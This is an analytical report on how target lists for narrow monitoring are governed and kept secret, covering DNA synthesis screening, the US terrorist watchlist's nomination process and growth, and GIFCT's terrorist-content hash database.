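# Governance and secrecy of the target lists used in narrow monitoring

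## What a target list is and why narrow monitoring depends on it

A scoped monitor is a system that checks many people, files or orders but flags only those that match a defined list. Examples include airlines' checks of passengers against names of suspected terrorists, filters that look for known terrorist videos, and DNA manufacturers' checks on customer orders. The target list is everything that defines what such a system flags: the written criteria for adding entries, the entries themselves, and the matching rule, which determines how close to an entry something must be to count as a match. Whoever controls the list therefore controls what the system flags. Governments and companies keep many of these lists partly or wholly secret.

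### One order, from sequence to decision

A laboratory that needs a gene can send its sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, to a synthesis company, which makes the DNA and ships it. A few orders contain a sequence of concern, a stretch of DNA or RNA that could contribute to serious harm, such as part of a virus able to start a pandemic. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system for finding such orders.

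The company's software cuts the order into overlapping windows of 30 and 42 letters. An order of 1,000 letters yields 971 windows of 30 letters. The software also translates the DNA into protein and cuts that into stretches of 20 amino acids. It then turns each piece into a hash, a short digital fingerprint from which nobody can directly compute the original. An outsider could still guess short pieces one by one and compare their hashes, so the hashing needs a secret key, which several separate servers hold in shares. The company sends the hashes to a database server, which looks for identical hashes among its entries and returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied".

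On a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that a laboratory owns and runs itself, that result is final. At a company, it is advice to a person who must decide whether to fill the order. Staff can see which publicly known hazard the order resembles, and companies sometimes ask the customer's biosafety authority whether the customer has permission to work with it. Baum and colleagues ran the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter fragments that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made. It flagged 0.91 per cent of the genes and denied 0.41 per cent. They traced the hits by hand and found that every denied gene came from a close relative of the hazard it had matched. The matches were sound, but even a sound match gives no information about the customer, who may well be a vaccine laboratory.

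A police check in the United States works similarly. *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a check that begins with a traffic stop. The officer or a dispatcher queries a national crime database. If the driver resembles someone on the terrorist watchlist, the officer receives an alert with instructions to call the Threat Screening Center, the FBI-run office that keeps the list, where an analyst decides whether this is the same person. But 12 of 26 law-enforcement bodies told GAO that their officers did not consistently report such encounters.

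### The layers of a list

Three cases show how much the things on a list can differ.

The terrorist watchlist, formally the Terrorist Screening Dataset, holds names, birth dates, fingerprints and other identifying details of people whom the US government links to terrorism. Agencies consult it when vetting air passengers and applicants for visas, passports and security clearances. The No Fly List is a small subset of it.

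The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a database where technology companies share hashes, or digital fingerprints, of terrorist videos, images and documents. Member companies compare material on their own platforms with these hashes. Some of the hashes are cryptographic and match only exact copies, while others are perceptual and also match files that look alike.

DNA synthesis companies check orders against databases of sequences of concern, such as SecureDNA's. Members of the industry's consortium do this voluntarily, and Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that these members account for 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis.

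In each case, the list itself consists of criteria, entries and a matching rule. A purpose justifies the list, and a match has a consequence. Any of these five can be public while others stay secret.

| Layer | Terrorist watchlist | Hash-sharing database | SecureDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Public | Public | Public |
| Criteria | Public for the No Fly List, partly withheld for the Selectee List | Public | Public |
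| Entries | Secret | Open to member companies as labelled hashes | All from publicly known hazards in 2024; the design allows secret ones |
| Matching rule | Identifying details needed for a match withheld | Types of hash public; members choose how to use them | Public: identical windows |
| Consequence | Public in outline | Each member sets its own | Public |

The watchlist column shows that officials can publish some parts of a list's workings and withhold others. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), the test for the No Fly List is public. It requires reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism and a threat of a specified kind, for example to an aircraft. The consequence is also public, namely that a listed person cannot board a flight to, from or over the United States. The government's general policy is neither to confirm nor to deny that a person is listed, though Americans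 whom it has kept off a flight can sometimes find out. For the Selectee List, the government publishes the consequence, which is extra screening at the airport, but withholds part of the criteria. A complaint that "the list is secret" may therefore concern the names, the rules or the closeness of the match, and a remedy for one of these does not change the others.

SecureDNA's designers wanted some entries hidden for a different reason. A database of every virus that could cause a pandemic would also show anyone who wanted to cause one which viruses to consider. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. SecureDNA's system would let a scientist who notices a new threat add it without revealing it to the database operator or even the other contributing scientists. The software is open to inspection except for the part that generates the database.

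### Why watch narrowly at all

Much of the interest in scoped monitors is a reaction to a proposal for far broader monitoring. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Most people would never use it. But he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would, whatever the punishment, which would mean over a hundred bombers in a country of 100 million. The government could not confiscate ingredients found in every house. Censorship would at best delay the spread of the method for a little while, because the government could not explain a ban on the research without giving the secret away, which is the information hazard again. Bostrom concludes that a society in this position would need to watch its citizens closely enough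 to stop an attack while someone was still preparing it.

He illustrates what that might involve with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software interprets the feed in real time, and officers review whatever the software flags as suspicious. He estimates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global output.

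Bostrom does not recommend building this. He leaves open whether any such technology awaits discovery, and he acknowledges the danger of despotism but declines to weigh it against the protection. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He also grants that targeted measures give partial protection against some threats, such as limiting DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers. He thinks ubiquitous surveillance would be needed for a *general* capacity, one that would work against inventions nobody has foreseen.

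A monitor can search thoroughly for one thing without revealing anything else. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gave an early version of this argument in a 2018 talk, *The future of surveillance*. A police officer who suspects a bomb in a bag can open the bag and see everything in it, or leave it shut and learn nothing. An ideal sniffer dog barks only at explosives, so the officer learns only whether the bag contains any, and the owner can hear for himself whether the dog barked.

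*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) develops the example of the dog into a general theory. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces an agreed standard of who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. The theory has five parts. Input privacy means that those who process the data cannot read it, and output privacy means that those who receive the result cannot work back to the data. Input verification establishes that the data came from a trusted source, and output verification establishes that the agreed computation took place. Flow governance concerns who has the authority to change the arrangement. SecureDNA comes fairly close to the dog on the first four parts. The order stays private, and the company learns whether it matched and gets a signed and dated statement that the check happened.

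Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects to the Panopticon on other grounds. In *d/acc* (2025), he quotes the freedom-tag passage and answers that the centre is often itself the source of risk. He wants ordinary people to hold defensive technology. In his sketch of a pandemic in 2042, people carry pocket air testers, and a software update lets the testers detect the new virus a day after scientists identify it. This is also a scoped monitor with a target list, but it alerts the person carrying it, who can then put on a mask.

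Narrow monitoring works for dangers that somebody can describe beforehand and that pass through a point where a check is possible. DNA orders meet both conditions reasonably well, since SecureDNA's staff watch for reports of new pathogens and update the database daily, with temporary entries until better ones are ready. A bomb made of glass and a battery meets neither, because nobody could have written the entry before its discovery and there would be no order form to screen afterwards. Narrow monitoring thus covers only some of the dangers for which Bostrom thought surveillance might be necessary, but that coverage is useful, and most existing proposals fall within it.

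### A list can grow while the monitor stays the same

A scoped monitor can respond quickly to a new virus because its target list is easy to update, but this is also its weak point. A handler can retrain an explosives dog to find cash, and travellers can't tell the difference. Software that compares hashes runs the same way whether the hashes stand for execution videos or for an opposition newspaper. The operator can widen the list without building a new system or asking for new access to people's files, so outsiders lose those chances to object.

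Trask and colleagues note that even with privacy and verification in place, the question of who can modify the flow remains open, and a malevolent operator could run a perfectly encrypted system against its users' interests. They suggest using cryptography to make several parties share control. That would stop one official from acting alone, but somebody still has to choose the parties, and shared control would not stop them from lengthening the list if they all wanted to.

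Secrecy makes the problem worse, even when it is cryptographic and well meant. The company can use SecureDNA's signed statement to prove that it screened an order against a particular version of the database, but it can't learn from the statement what that version contained.

Both older cases have grown in this way. GIFCT's database at first covered images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. In 2019 GIFCT added footage that attackers make of their own violence, and after a review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and links to listed material. In 2025 the FBI announced it was extending the terrorist watchlist to members of drug cartels and gangs that the government had newly designated as terrorist organisations (reprinted by Punjab Outlook as *The Terrorist Screening Center Changes Name to the Threat Screening Center*). Giaritelli (2026), in *12,000 suspected terrorists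 anticipated at US border in 2026*, reports that border officers were on course to encounter 12,292 known or suspected terrorists that year, 16 times as many as before, and attributes the rise to the cartel designations.

Neither example is evidence of abuse. GIFCT gave reasons for its expansions, including a wish to correct a bias towards Islamist groups, and the FBI put out a press statement. The public could follow these changes because the published criteria changed. If an official read the same criteria more loosely and added entries accordingly, there would be no published change for the public to follow.

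### What a longer list does to false flags

Widening also has a cost that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Every entry is one more thing that an innocent person or file can resemble by accident. The expected number of false flags is

E = N × L × f

where N is the number of items checked, L the number of entries, and f the false-match rate per pair, that is, the chance that one item wrongly matches one entry.

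Suppose a system checks 10 million travellers a day against a list of 2.4 million entries, and a traveller wrongly matches any given entry once in a trillion comparisons. The system makes 24 trillion comparisons a day, so the expected number of false flags is 24 a day, or 8,760 a year. Doubling the list to 4.8 million entries doubles this to 48 a day. These inputs are all illustrative, though the list length isn't far from the roughly 2 million people reported in CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people*.

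In this example, a traveller's risk of being wrongly flagged is only about one in 417,000 per check. But if ten people who really are on the list also travelled that day, 24 of the 34 flags the analyst receives would concern the wrong person.

The doubling holds only if the new entries are as precise as the old ones, and they may not be. GAO describes people whom screeners mistake for someone on the watchlist because they share a similar name or date of birth. A record with a common name and little else will match far more strangers than one with fingerprints, so if a list doubles in size by adding such records, its errors more than double. A looser matching rule increases the errors from every entry at once. For example, a perceptual hash that is loose enough to recognise a video after someone has cropped it will also match more unrelated videos.

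Exact matching on long strings makes f so low that the length of the list almost doesn't matter. Baum and colleagues estimate that a DNA database could hold up to 100 trillion entries and produce only one random false alarm a month. But real genes are not random, and harmless organisms share many stretches with dangerous ones, so SecureDNA's curators remove entries that also appear in harmless sequences. In the test on real orders, about 4 per cent of the sequences matched something before this pruning, which removed the match for roughly two-thirds of them.

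## How the US terrorist watchlist is filled and why it grows

Officials add names to the US terrorist watchlist by judging what a person has done or might do. SecureDNA's curators can compare a proposed entry with harmless sequences before they keep it, but nobody has an equivalent test for a name on the watchlist. The list's contents therefore depend on what evidence officials must provide and how readily names are removed.

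### From an embassy report to an airport check

The US government calls any proposed change to the watchlist a nomination. *The Terrorist Watchlist*, Sacco's briefing for members of Congress, lists new names, deletions, downgrades and extra details for existing records as nominations. An agency that submits 1,000 nominations may therefore have proposed far fewer than 1,000 new people.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Screening Database* (2016) explains that the process starts with an official called an "originator". Originators work at federal agencies and come across names in raw reports or case files. Some of this material comes from embassies and consulates, and some from foreign governments that have agreed to exchange information about suspects.

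Suppose a consular officer hears from a local contact that a foreign citizen has trained with an armed group. She writes a report, and a reviewer in her department decides whether it meets the standard for the list. If it does, the department sends it to the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, because the case has an international link. NCTC keeps a classified database, the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE), which holds the man's identifying details and the "derogatory information", meaning the reasons for suspecting him. NCTC staff review the nomination and pass it to the Threat Screening Center, where analysts review it again and make the final decision. Reviewers at any stage should reject a nomination that does not meet the standard.

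A purely domestic case takes a shorter route because only the FBI may investigate and nominate. An agent can open a counterterrorism investigation and submit the person's name to the Threat Screening Center. If the investigation finds no link to terrorism, the FBI must close it and ask the Center to remove the person. Other departments lend the Center staff, but the FBI runs it, so the bureau can control a domestic nomination from first suspicion to final approval.

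TIDE is classified, but GAO describes the watchlist as an unclassified, though sensitive, extract of its identifying details. Because the reasons for listing a person stay in TIDE, the Center can share the extract with people who have no security clearance, such as a county police dispatcher. But the dispatcher can't tell whether three governments have tracked a man for years or a single informant has named him.

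The Center then sends different parts of the list to different users. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, receives the No Fly List and two lists of people for extra screening. All the screening agencies receive the default group, which GAO labels "Other Known or Suspected Terrorists". Records also go to border officers, police (through the national crime database), and foreign governments that have signed sharing agreements. Federal agencies consult the list when they run background checks on buyers of firearms and explosives, and when they vet port and other transport workers for the credentials they need. One decision at the Center can therefore affect a person in many places, and each receiving agency sets its own rules.

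### What an official has to show

The general standard for nominating someone to the watchlist is reasonable suspicion. The official must rely on "articulable intelligence or information" that, given all the circumstances, creates a reasonable suspicion that the person is engaging in terrorism, has done so or intends to. Preparing for, aiding or furthering terrorism also counts. The official must be able to state the grounds for suspicion, so a hunch is not enough, but no criminal charge or conviction is required.

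American police also use a standard called reasonable suspicion for street stops. It allows an officer to stop someone briefly, whereas an arrest requires the more demanding standard of probable cause. The low threshold is easier to defend for a stop because the officer either finds something within minutes or lets the person go. A watchlist entry can last for years without the suspicion being resolved.

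A nomination under this standard must also include enough identifying detail for an analyst to tell whether a traveller is the listed person. This requirement protects other people with similar names, but it does not test whether the suspicion is sound.

The No Fly List has a stricter test in addition to the general one. A person must either pose a threat of terrorism against an aircraft, the United States itself or a US government facility abroad, or pose a threat of violent terrorism anywhere and be capable of carrying it out. Under the second criterion, the government can bar people from flying even if they have never threatened an aircraft.

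The Selectee List has criteria beyond the general watchlist standard, some of them secret, but travellers can face extra airport screening without meeting them. The Expanded Selectee List includes people who meet only the general standard, and according to GAO they may receive the same treatment as people on the Selectee List, including a federal air marshal on their flight. Publishing the Selectee criteria would therefore not help many travellers work out why officers keep searching their bags.

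Finally, some people are on the watchlist because of a connection to known or suspected terrorists, although they do not meet the reasonable-suspicion standard. GAO calls them "Watchlist Exceptions". The Center shares their records mainly with the Departments of Homeland Security and State for immigration and visa checks. They face milder consequences than others on the list. An American citizen in this group may lose access to TSA PreCheck, which gives low-risk passengers faster screening, and a permanent resident may face closer immigration checks.

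### Who writes the criteria

The system grew out of a September 2003 directive in which President George W. Bush ordered the attorney general to set up an organisation to consolidate the government's terrorism screening. The State Department, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the CIA agreed how to divide the work in a memorandum of understanding the same day. Presidential directives in 2004 and 2008 extended the arrangements, the second to fingerprints and other biometrics.

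The detailed criteria come from the Watchlisting Advisory Council, an informal group of officials from the agencies that supply and use the names. No statute gives the council its authority. It proposes changes, and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, approves them. The guidance is unpublished, although an older edition has leaked. Federal agencies usually have to publish proposed changes to ordinary regulations and invite comments, but changes to the watchlisting guidance involve neither step.

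In August 2025, GAO published the general standard for getting on the list and both routes onto the No Fly List. Journalists sometimes overstate the secrecy. Klippenstein, for example, later wrote in *Secretive Watchlisting Center Executing NSPM-7* that even the criteria for getting on the list are secret. The guidance contains more detailed rules, such as what kind of source is good enough and how much corroboration a claim needs. Loosening those rules would not change the published standard.

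### Several sizes for one list

Before September 2001, the US government barred fewer than 20 named people from flights. The watchlist had about 120,000 names when it began in 2003. By August 2024 it covered about 1.1 million people, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members can read classified files. Fewer than 6,000 of them, or about half of one per cent, were "US persons", meaning citizens and permanent residents.

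Other published figures are much higher. Axios' *About 2 million people now on U.S. terrorism watchlist* (2023) repeated the CBS News estimate eight months before the date of the board's count, and nothing suggests that the government removed 900,000 people in between. More likely, the higher figure counts records instead of people. The watchlist contains about 1.8 million records, and one person can have several, for instance under an alias or a second spelling of an Arabic name. With 1.1 million people on the list, that is about 1.6 records per person. CBS's figure looks like a rounded count of records mistaken for a count of people. Sacco's briefing gives another figure that is easy to confuse with these, the roughly 2.5 million identities in TIDE in October 2020. TIDE is the larger classified database behind the watchlist, and not everyone in it qualifies for the list.

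| Date | Number | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2001 | Fewer than 20 | Names barred from flights |
| Launch in 2003 | About 120,000 | Names on the watchlist |
| June 2017 | About 1.2 million | People on the watchlist |
| December 2023 | About 2 million | Reported as people, probably records |
| August 2024 | About 1.1 million | People on the watchlist |

The June 2017 figure comes from a federal lawsuit over the list. Compared with the launch figure, it suggests roughly tenfold growth in 14 years, though a count of names is not quite the same as a count of people. The number of people then seems to have stopped rising for seven years, which the headlines about 2 million obscured.

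The No Fly List had 44,000 names in 2006 and covered 81,000 people in 2016. The second figure is 84 per cent higher than the first, but the number of people probably grew by more than that, because some people would have been listed under several names in 2006.

### Additions and removals

A simple model helps to show what would make the list grow. If N is the number of people on it at the start of a year, A the number the Center adds and R the number it removes, then

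N next year = N + A − R

The oversight board published figures for 2016 to 2022. In 2022 the Center accepted about 79,700 additions and removed about 18,300 people, a net gain of roughly 61,400. The net gain is slightly approximate because one figure covers the federal fiscal year, which starts in October, and the other covers the calendar year.

The list's long-run size depends on removals as well as additions. If the list holds 1.1 million people, 18,300 removals a year is a rate of about 1.7 per cent. At that rate, if everyone had the same chance of removal, half of today's entries would still be there in about 40 years. If the removal rate held and additions stayed at 79,700 a year, the list would grow until removals equalled additions, at about 4.8 million people. A government could halve that ceiling by either doubling the removal rate or halving additions.

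The model fits the past badly. A gain of 61,400 a year from June 2017 would have produced a list of more than 1.6 million people by August 2024, half a million more than the board counted. Either the Center removed many more people in some other years, perhaps in a clean-up, or the figures for additions and removals do not count quite the same thing as the total. Some of the "additions" might, for example, be new records for people already on the list. The mismatch between fiscal and calendar years is far too small to explain the gap. The 2022 figures are therefore good evidence that ordinary additions exceeded ordinary removals that year, but they don't reliably predict where the total is heading.

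### Why adding a name is the safer choice

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a young Nigerian, tried to blow up a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit with explosives sewn into his underwear. The bomb caught fire without exploding, and passengers and crew overpowered him. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him the month before. NCTC had put him in TIDE, but staff had judged the evidence too weak to put him on the watchlist, so he boarded without any special check.

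President Obama publicly blamed a systemic failure, and the agencies rewrote the guidance. From 2010, one credible source could be enough to list someone, where officials had previously looked for more. This did not require changing the words "reasonable suspicion". At the end of that year, officials said the list had grown modestly, by about 5 per cent to 440,000 people.

By June 2017 the list was nearly three times as long. Part of this growth came from the rise of the Islamic State, which had meanwhile drawn tens of thousands of foreign recruits to Syria and Iraq, many of whom would have qualified even under the old rule. In 2012 GAO had urged the government to routinely assess the effects of its changes since the failed bombing, which suggests that agencies were not measuring them at the time.

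The episode shows the incentive that officials face. When an attacker turns out to have been in the files but not on the list, there are hearings and front pages, and somebody has to explain the decision. When an official lists a harmless person, usually nothing happens to the official. A little arithmetic shows how far this could push a decision. Let M be the cost to the official of missing an attacker, W the cost to the official of a wrong entry, and p the probability that the person really is dangerous. An official who cared only about those costs would add the name whenever

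p > W ÷ (W + M)

If a miss would hurt the official 1,000 times as much as a wrong entry, the official has an incentive to list anyone whose chance of being dangerous is above about 0.1 per cent, or one in 1,000. The ratio is invented, and real officials also have a legal standard to apply and presumably some wish to apply it properly. But a standard like reasonable suspicion leaves room for judgement in doubtful cases, where the incentive can influence the decision.

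Secrecy, which officials say protects their sources, reduces W further. A man who is turned down for a job because of an entry he has never heard of cannot complain to the person who made it. According to Axios, thousands of people have complained of being wrongly treated as suspected terrorists, but their complaints go to a central office, and GAO's account of the process mentions no penalty for the originator of a bad entry.

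The same reasoning applies with more force to removing names. GAO gives three ways in which a properly added entry can become wrong: the original information turns out to be false, an innocent traveller's details end up in a suspect's record, or the person's circumstances change, for instance because they cut ties with a suspect. In each case, somebody has to review the file and sign off on a removal that would look terrible if it proved mistaken, while leaving the entry alone requires no decision. Of 289 complaints by Americans that concerned the watchlist, 88 ended in removal, so a second review can change the outcome, although people who complain are not a random sample.

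Police encounters could also provide new information, and GAO thinks that reporting them more consistently would make the records more accurate. Because local forces report encounters inconsistently, the Center misses sightings and also chances to find out that a record is wrong.

The board's figures show that nominations fell after 2017 and that the Center rejected more of them. Fear of blame alone does not explain either change, or why the number of people on the list levelled off. Reviewers also have a reason to reject weak entries, since each one produces false matches that analysts must sort out. The supply of suspects changes too, and it probably shrank after the Islamic State lost its territory. The fall in nominations is hard to interpret, however, because nominations include updates and deletions, so it could reflect less maintenance of existing entries as well as fewer new names.

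According to an official figure, Americans make up half of one per cent of the list. This small share is further evidence that the consequences officials face for listing someone can change. An intelligence official who spoke anonymously to Klippenstein attributed it to the FBI's own rules and to limits that followed the Watergate scandal and the later revelations about mass surveillance. He said officials could not lawfully list an American dissenter without evidence that a crime had been committed or was imminent. One unnamed source is weak support for a general claim about the law, and GAO's description of the exceptions shows that the formal criteria are looser than that. But the official figure fits the idea that officials list people more cautiously when they could get into trouble for a wrong entry.

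### Cartels become terrorist organisations

Everything so far concerns how officials apply a definition of terrorism. In 2025 the government changed what the definition covers.

On 20 February 2025 the State Department designated eight Latin American criminal groups as foreign terrorist organisations, including the Sinaloa cartel, the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua and MS-13. The US had already sanctioned seven of them as drug traffickers or transnational criminals, some since 2009. The new designation made the groups' members eligible for the terrorist watchlist, though the groups had not begun any new kind of activity.

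When officials decide which individuals to put on the secret watchlist, they consult the State Department's public list of terrorist organisations. Adding a group to the public list can therefore make thousands of people eligible for the watchlist without any change to the watchlisting criteria. Outsiders can see the group's name on the day it is designated, but they have no way to learn how many people are added to the watchlist as a result.

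Designating a gang as a foreign terrorist organisation also changes how names reach the watchlist, because the gang then has an international link by definition. The FBI is the sole nominator for purely domestic terrorism, but names connected with a designated gang can go through NCTC, which receives information from many more agencies.

In an email of 9 May 2025, the FBI asked local police for the names of people they believed had links to the eight groups, and for information about members' relatives and associates, according to Reuters' *FBI looks to add drug cartel suspects to terror watch list*. Agencies that held such information were "required to share" it with NCTC, and the Threat Screening Center would then lead the work of deciding whom to add. The group Property of the People obtained the email through a public-records request, and the National Sheriffs' Association confirmed receiving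 it. In late July a state office that passes intelligence between police and federal agencies sent out instructions for submitting names.

A request for relatives' names does not by itself put them on the watchlist. Under the published standard, officials must still have reasonable suspicion about each individual, and a former official told Reuters that friends and associates would not be added automatically. The standard has exceptions, presumably the ones GAO describes for people with a connection to a suspect. A cartel member's sister might then avoid being labeled a terrorist but still lose her expedited airport screening or face a harder immigration check.

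Critics worry more about the evidence. Civil-rights groups told Reuters that the government has sometimes identified gang members by their tattoos and clothing. Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union called the existing system "notoriously error-prone". Spencer Reynolds, a former lawyer at the Department of Homeland Security, said it was unclear whether a street dealer counts as a terrorist if he does not know that his supplier works for a designated cartel. An armed group usually knows who its members are, but a drug market involves couriers, customers, landlords and relatives, and the phrase "in aid of" could cover many of them.

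The government says that the groups kill Americans and that the list helps to stop them. The White House and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told Reuters that they would use every legal means to prevent such killings. The FBI declined to answer detailed questions about the email and referred to an earlier statement that called watchlisting "an effective tripwire" against violent criminals, drug traffickers and people smugglers. Anna Kelly, a White House spokesperson, told the military news site Task & Purpose that the designations help law enforcement and cut the groups off from money and other support. These arguments for designating cartels do not settle whether the terrorist watchlist is the right place for every person whom the police associate with one.

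Thomas Brzozowski, formerly the Justice Department's counsel for domestic terrorism, thinks it is a mistake to classify cartels as terrorists. He told The Washington Times (2025) that cartels mainly want profit, whereas terrorists want to terrorise, and that the law against foreign drug kingpins already gives the government tools against cartels. The government had also kept a separate watchlist for transnational organised crime, which may have let officials flag traffickers to border officers without calling them terrorists. GAO found that watchlist's guidance out of date in 2019.

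The State Department designated 18 groups as foreign terrorist organizations in the ten years before President Trump's second term, with no more than six in any year, according to Task & Purpose. It added 25 in 2025 alone, The Washington Times reports. The number of Latin American and Caribbean groups on the list rose from eight to 21, the latest of them from Ecuador, according to *Trump list of US-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America*, a 2026 Associated Press story published by WFTV.

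Border officers had been encountering a few dozen listed people a month. By October 2025 the figure was close to 1,000, which is consistent with Giaritelli's projection of about 12,000 for 2026. The increase is strong evidence that many cartel suspects were added to the list, but it does not measure the list's length. A few thousand new entries for people who often cross the Mexican border could produce more encounters than a million entries for people who live in Yemen or Pakistan and never come near it.

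The FBI also warned police in its May email that they would see more alerts. It said it had added 300,000 immigration records to the national crime database, including those of people facing administrative warrants for removal. These records are separate from the terrorist watchlist, but an officer at a traffic stop searches both through the same system.

### The 2025 memorandum on domestic terrorism

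President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on 25 September 2025. (A different memorandum, from his first term in 2017, has the same number.) In the memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), he attributes recent assassinations, riots and attacks on immigration officers to organised campaigns, and calls for a strategy to investigate everyone who takes part, including the networks and funders behind them.

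Haas (2026), in *The Trump administration's global campaign against 'radical left terrorism'*, describes the memorandum as a departure from counterterrorism policy that mainly targeted foreign threats. At the signing, Stephen Miller, the president's homeland security adviser, presented it as the first whole-of-government effort to dismantle left-wing terrorism. Jindia and Benavidez (2026) acknowledge in *Enemies of the State*, a fiercely critical report for the advocacy group Free Press, that the memorandum gives the government no new legal powers. They object to how it coordinates agencies and directs existing powers at protesters and civil-society groups.

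The memorandum could lengthen the watchlist even without changing the criteria for nomination. The FBI may nominate the subject of an investigation, so more investigations mean more people it could nominate. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September 2025 that domestic-terrorism investigations had risen by 300 per cent, to four times their earlier number. He gave that figure before the president signed the memorandum, so the increase had other causes. Patel said that much of the increase was in a new category, "Nihilistic Violent Extremism". The number of those investigations that led to a nomination is not public.

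It is on record that the Terrorist Screening Center became the Threat Screening Center in March 2025, that its announcement referred to "all national security threats", and that Patel said "We're expanding the watchlist". All of this came six months before NSPM-7 and accompanied the campaign against cartels. There is weaker evidence that the Center has a leading role in carrying out NSPM-7 and that officials would create a new category of people to list under it. Both claims rest on Klippenstein's anonymous official, who was describing what he expected to happen. He thought it might take a while because the FBI would first have to write the rules. The FBI declined to comment to Klippenstein on the Center's director, budget and staff, citing a government shutdown.

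Later reporting supports the broader claim that the FBI has set up structures to carry out the memorandum. Talking Points Memo's *FBI Builds Out National NSPM-7 Center to Track Dissent, Docs Show* uses documents to describe a national centre with staff from across federal law enforcement, including agents and analysts from the tax authority. This centre is separate from the Threat Screening Center, and its existence doesn't establish that anyone is on the watchlist for dissent. Yousef (2026), in *How the Trump administration is using a post-9/11 counterterrorism tool at home*, an NPR report from 1 December, also finds growing evidence that the government is using methods from the years after 2001 against domestic targets.

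Foreign terrorist designations could give agencies another way to watchlist some of those targets. In November 2025 the State Department moved to designate four "Antifa groups" in Germany, Italy and Greece as foreign terrorist organisations, which Salon (2025) interprets as preparation for action against activists in the United States. The cartel designations show how that might work. The government would consider an American who sent money to one of the European groups to be linked to international terrorism, and agencies other than the FBI could then nominate him. Officials would still need reasonable suspicion that he had aided terrorism, and no public evidence shows that they have used the designations in this way.

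Nobody outside the government can say how much all this has lengthened the list. The most recent official total, for August 2024, predates the cartel designations and NSPM-7. GAO's public reports since then omit the numbers because agencies consider them sensitive. The oversight board published its total in January 2025, and days later the administration dismissed three of its four members. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported that the board still had only one member in April 2026.

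## How companies decide what terrorist-content databases and AI misuse filters flag

Companies decide which files go into the hash-sharing database for terrorist content, and governments have no access to it, according to GIFCT's *FAQs*. This differs from the US terrorist watchlist, where government officials decide which names to include. Companies also write the rules for AI misuse filters, which are meant to stop chatbots from helping people build weapons or break into computers. The database holds fingerprints of particular files, but an AI filter has to assess new text, so its target list consists mostly of written criteria.

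### How one company's discovery reaches the others

Suppose a moderator at a video site finds a clip in which the Islamic State celebrates a bombing. The site takes it down under its own rules. If the clip also meets GIFCT's criteria, the site can compute a hash of it and add the hash to the database, with labels for the kind of content and the group behind it. The site does not add the clip itself or any information about the user who posted it.

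*Broadening the GIFCT Hash-Sharing Database Taxonomy* (GIFCT, 2021) describes how the main method for images works. The software turns the picture grey, shrinks it to a standard size and applies a discrete cosine transform, which breaks the picture into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark. The result is a string of 256 bits. Pictures that look alike produce strings that differ in only a few bits, so a computer can compare two pictures by counting the differing bits, a number called the Hamming distance. A company that accepts up to 30 differing bits as a match, for example, has a looser rule than one that stops at 10. The software also scores each picture for detail, and a featureless image scores zero.

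Other members regularly check material on their platforms against the database. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* gives an example in which a second platform finds a match, sends the file to a human reviewer and then acts under its own policy. Adding a hash does not remove anything from other members' sites. Members can use the labels to choose which hashes to search for. For example, a platform that permits some violent footage might search only for recruitment material.

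A reviewer who thinks an entry is wrong can record a disagreement with its label or its inclusion in the database. Every participating member can see the comment, but the entry stays. *Human Rights Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021), a review GIFCT commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), found that only the company that had contributed a hash could remove it. It suggested automatically suspending any hash that attracted enough disputes.

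The process has corrected at least one clear mistake. One company questioned two hashes that another had contributed, and the contributor reviewed the material. GIFCT (2022) reported that it was a music video with nothing violent, graphic or explicit in it, and the contributor removed the hashes. The error came to light because the company that questioned the hashes had a copy of the video and raised an objection.

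### What the published criteria allow

The founding companies had no common definition of terrorism, so they settled on material from groups on the UN Security Council's Consolidated Sanctions List, which member states amend through their own procedure. In practice, nearly all the early hashes were of material from al-Qaeda, the Taliban, the Islamic State and other UN-designated groups.

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live. He belonged to no group on the UN list, but the companies made an exception for his video. The following month they set up the Content Incident Protocol, a procedure for deciding when to make further exceptions. To qualify, an incident had to involve a real attack, a recording or live stream of it, footage of murder or attempted murder, and distribution on members' platforms or so widely elsewhere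 that it seemed bound to reach them. By 2021 GIFCT had declared only two such incidents out of more than 100 candidates.

GIFCT members could share hashes of the Christchurch video but not of the gunman's manifesto, which the man who attacked a Walmart in El Paso later that year cited as an inspiration. The manifesto's author was not on the UN list, and the database could handle images and videos but not PDF documents. GIFCT commissioned proposals from outside experts, and in 2021 it decided to add manifestos, branded publications and web links.

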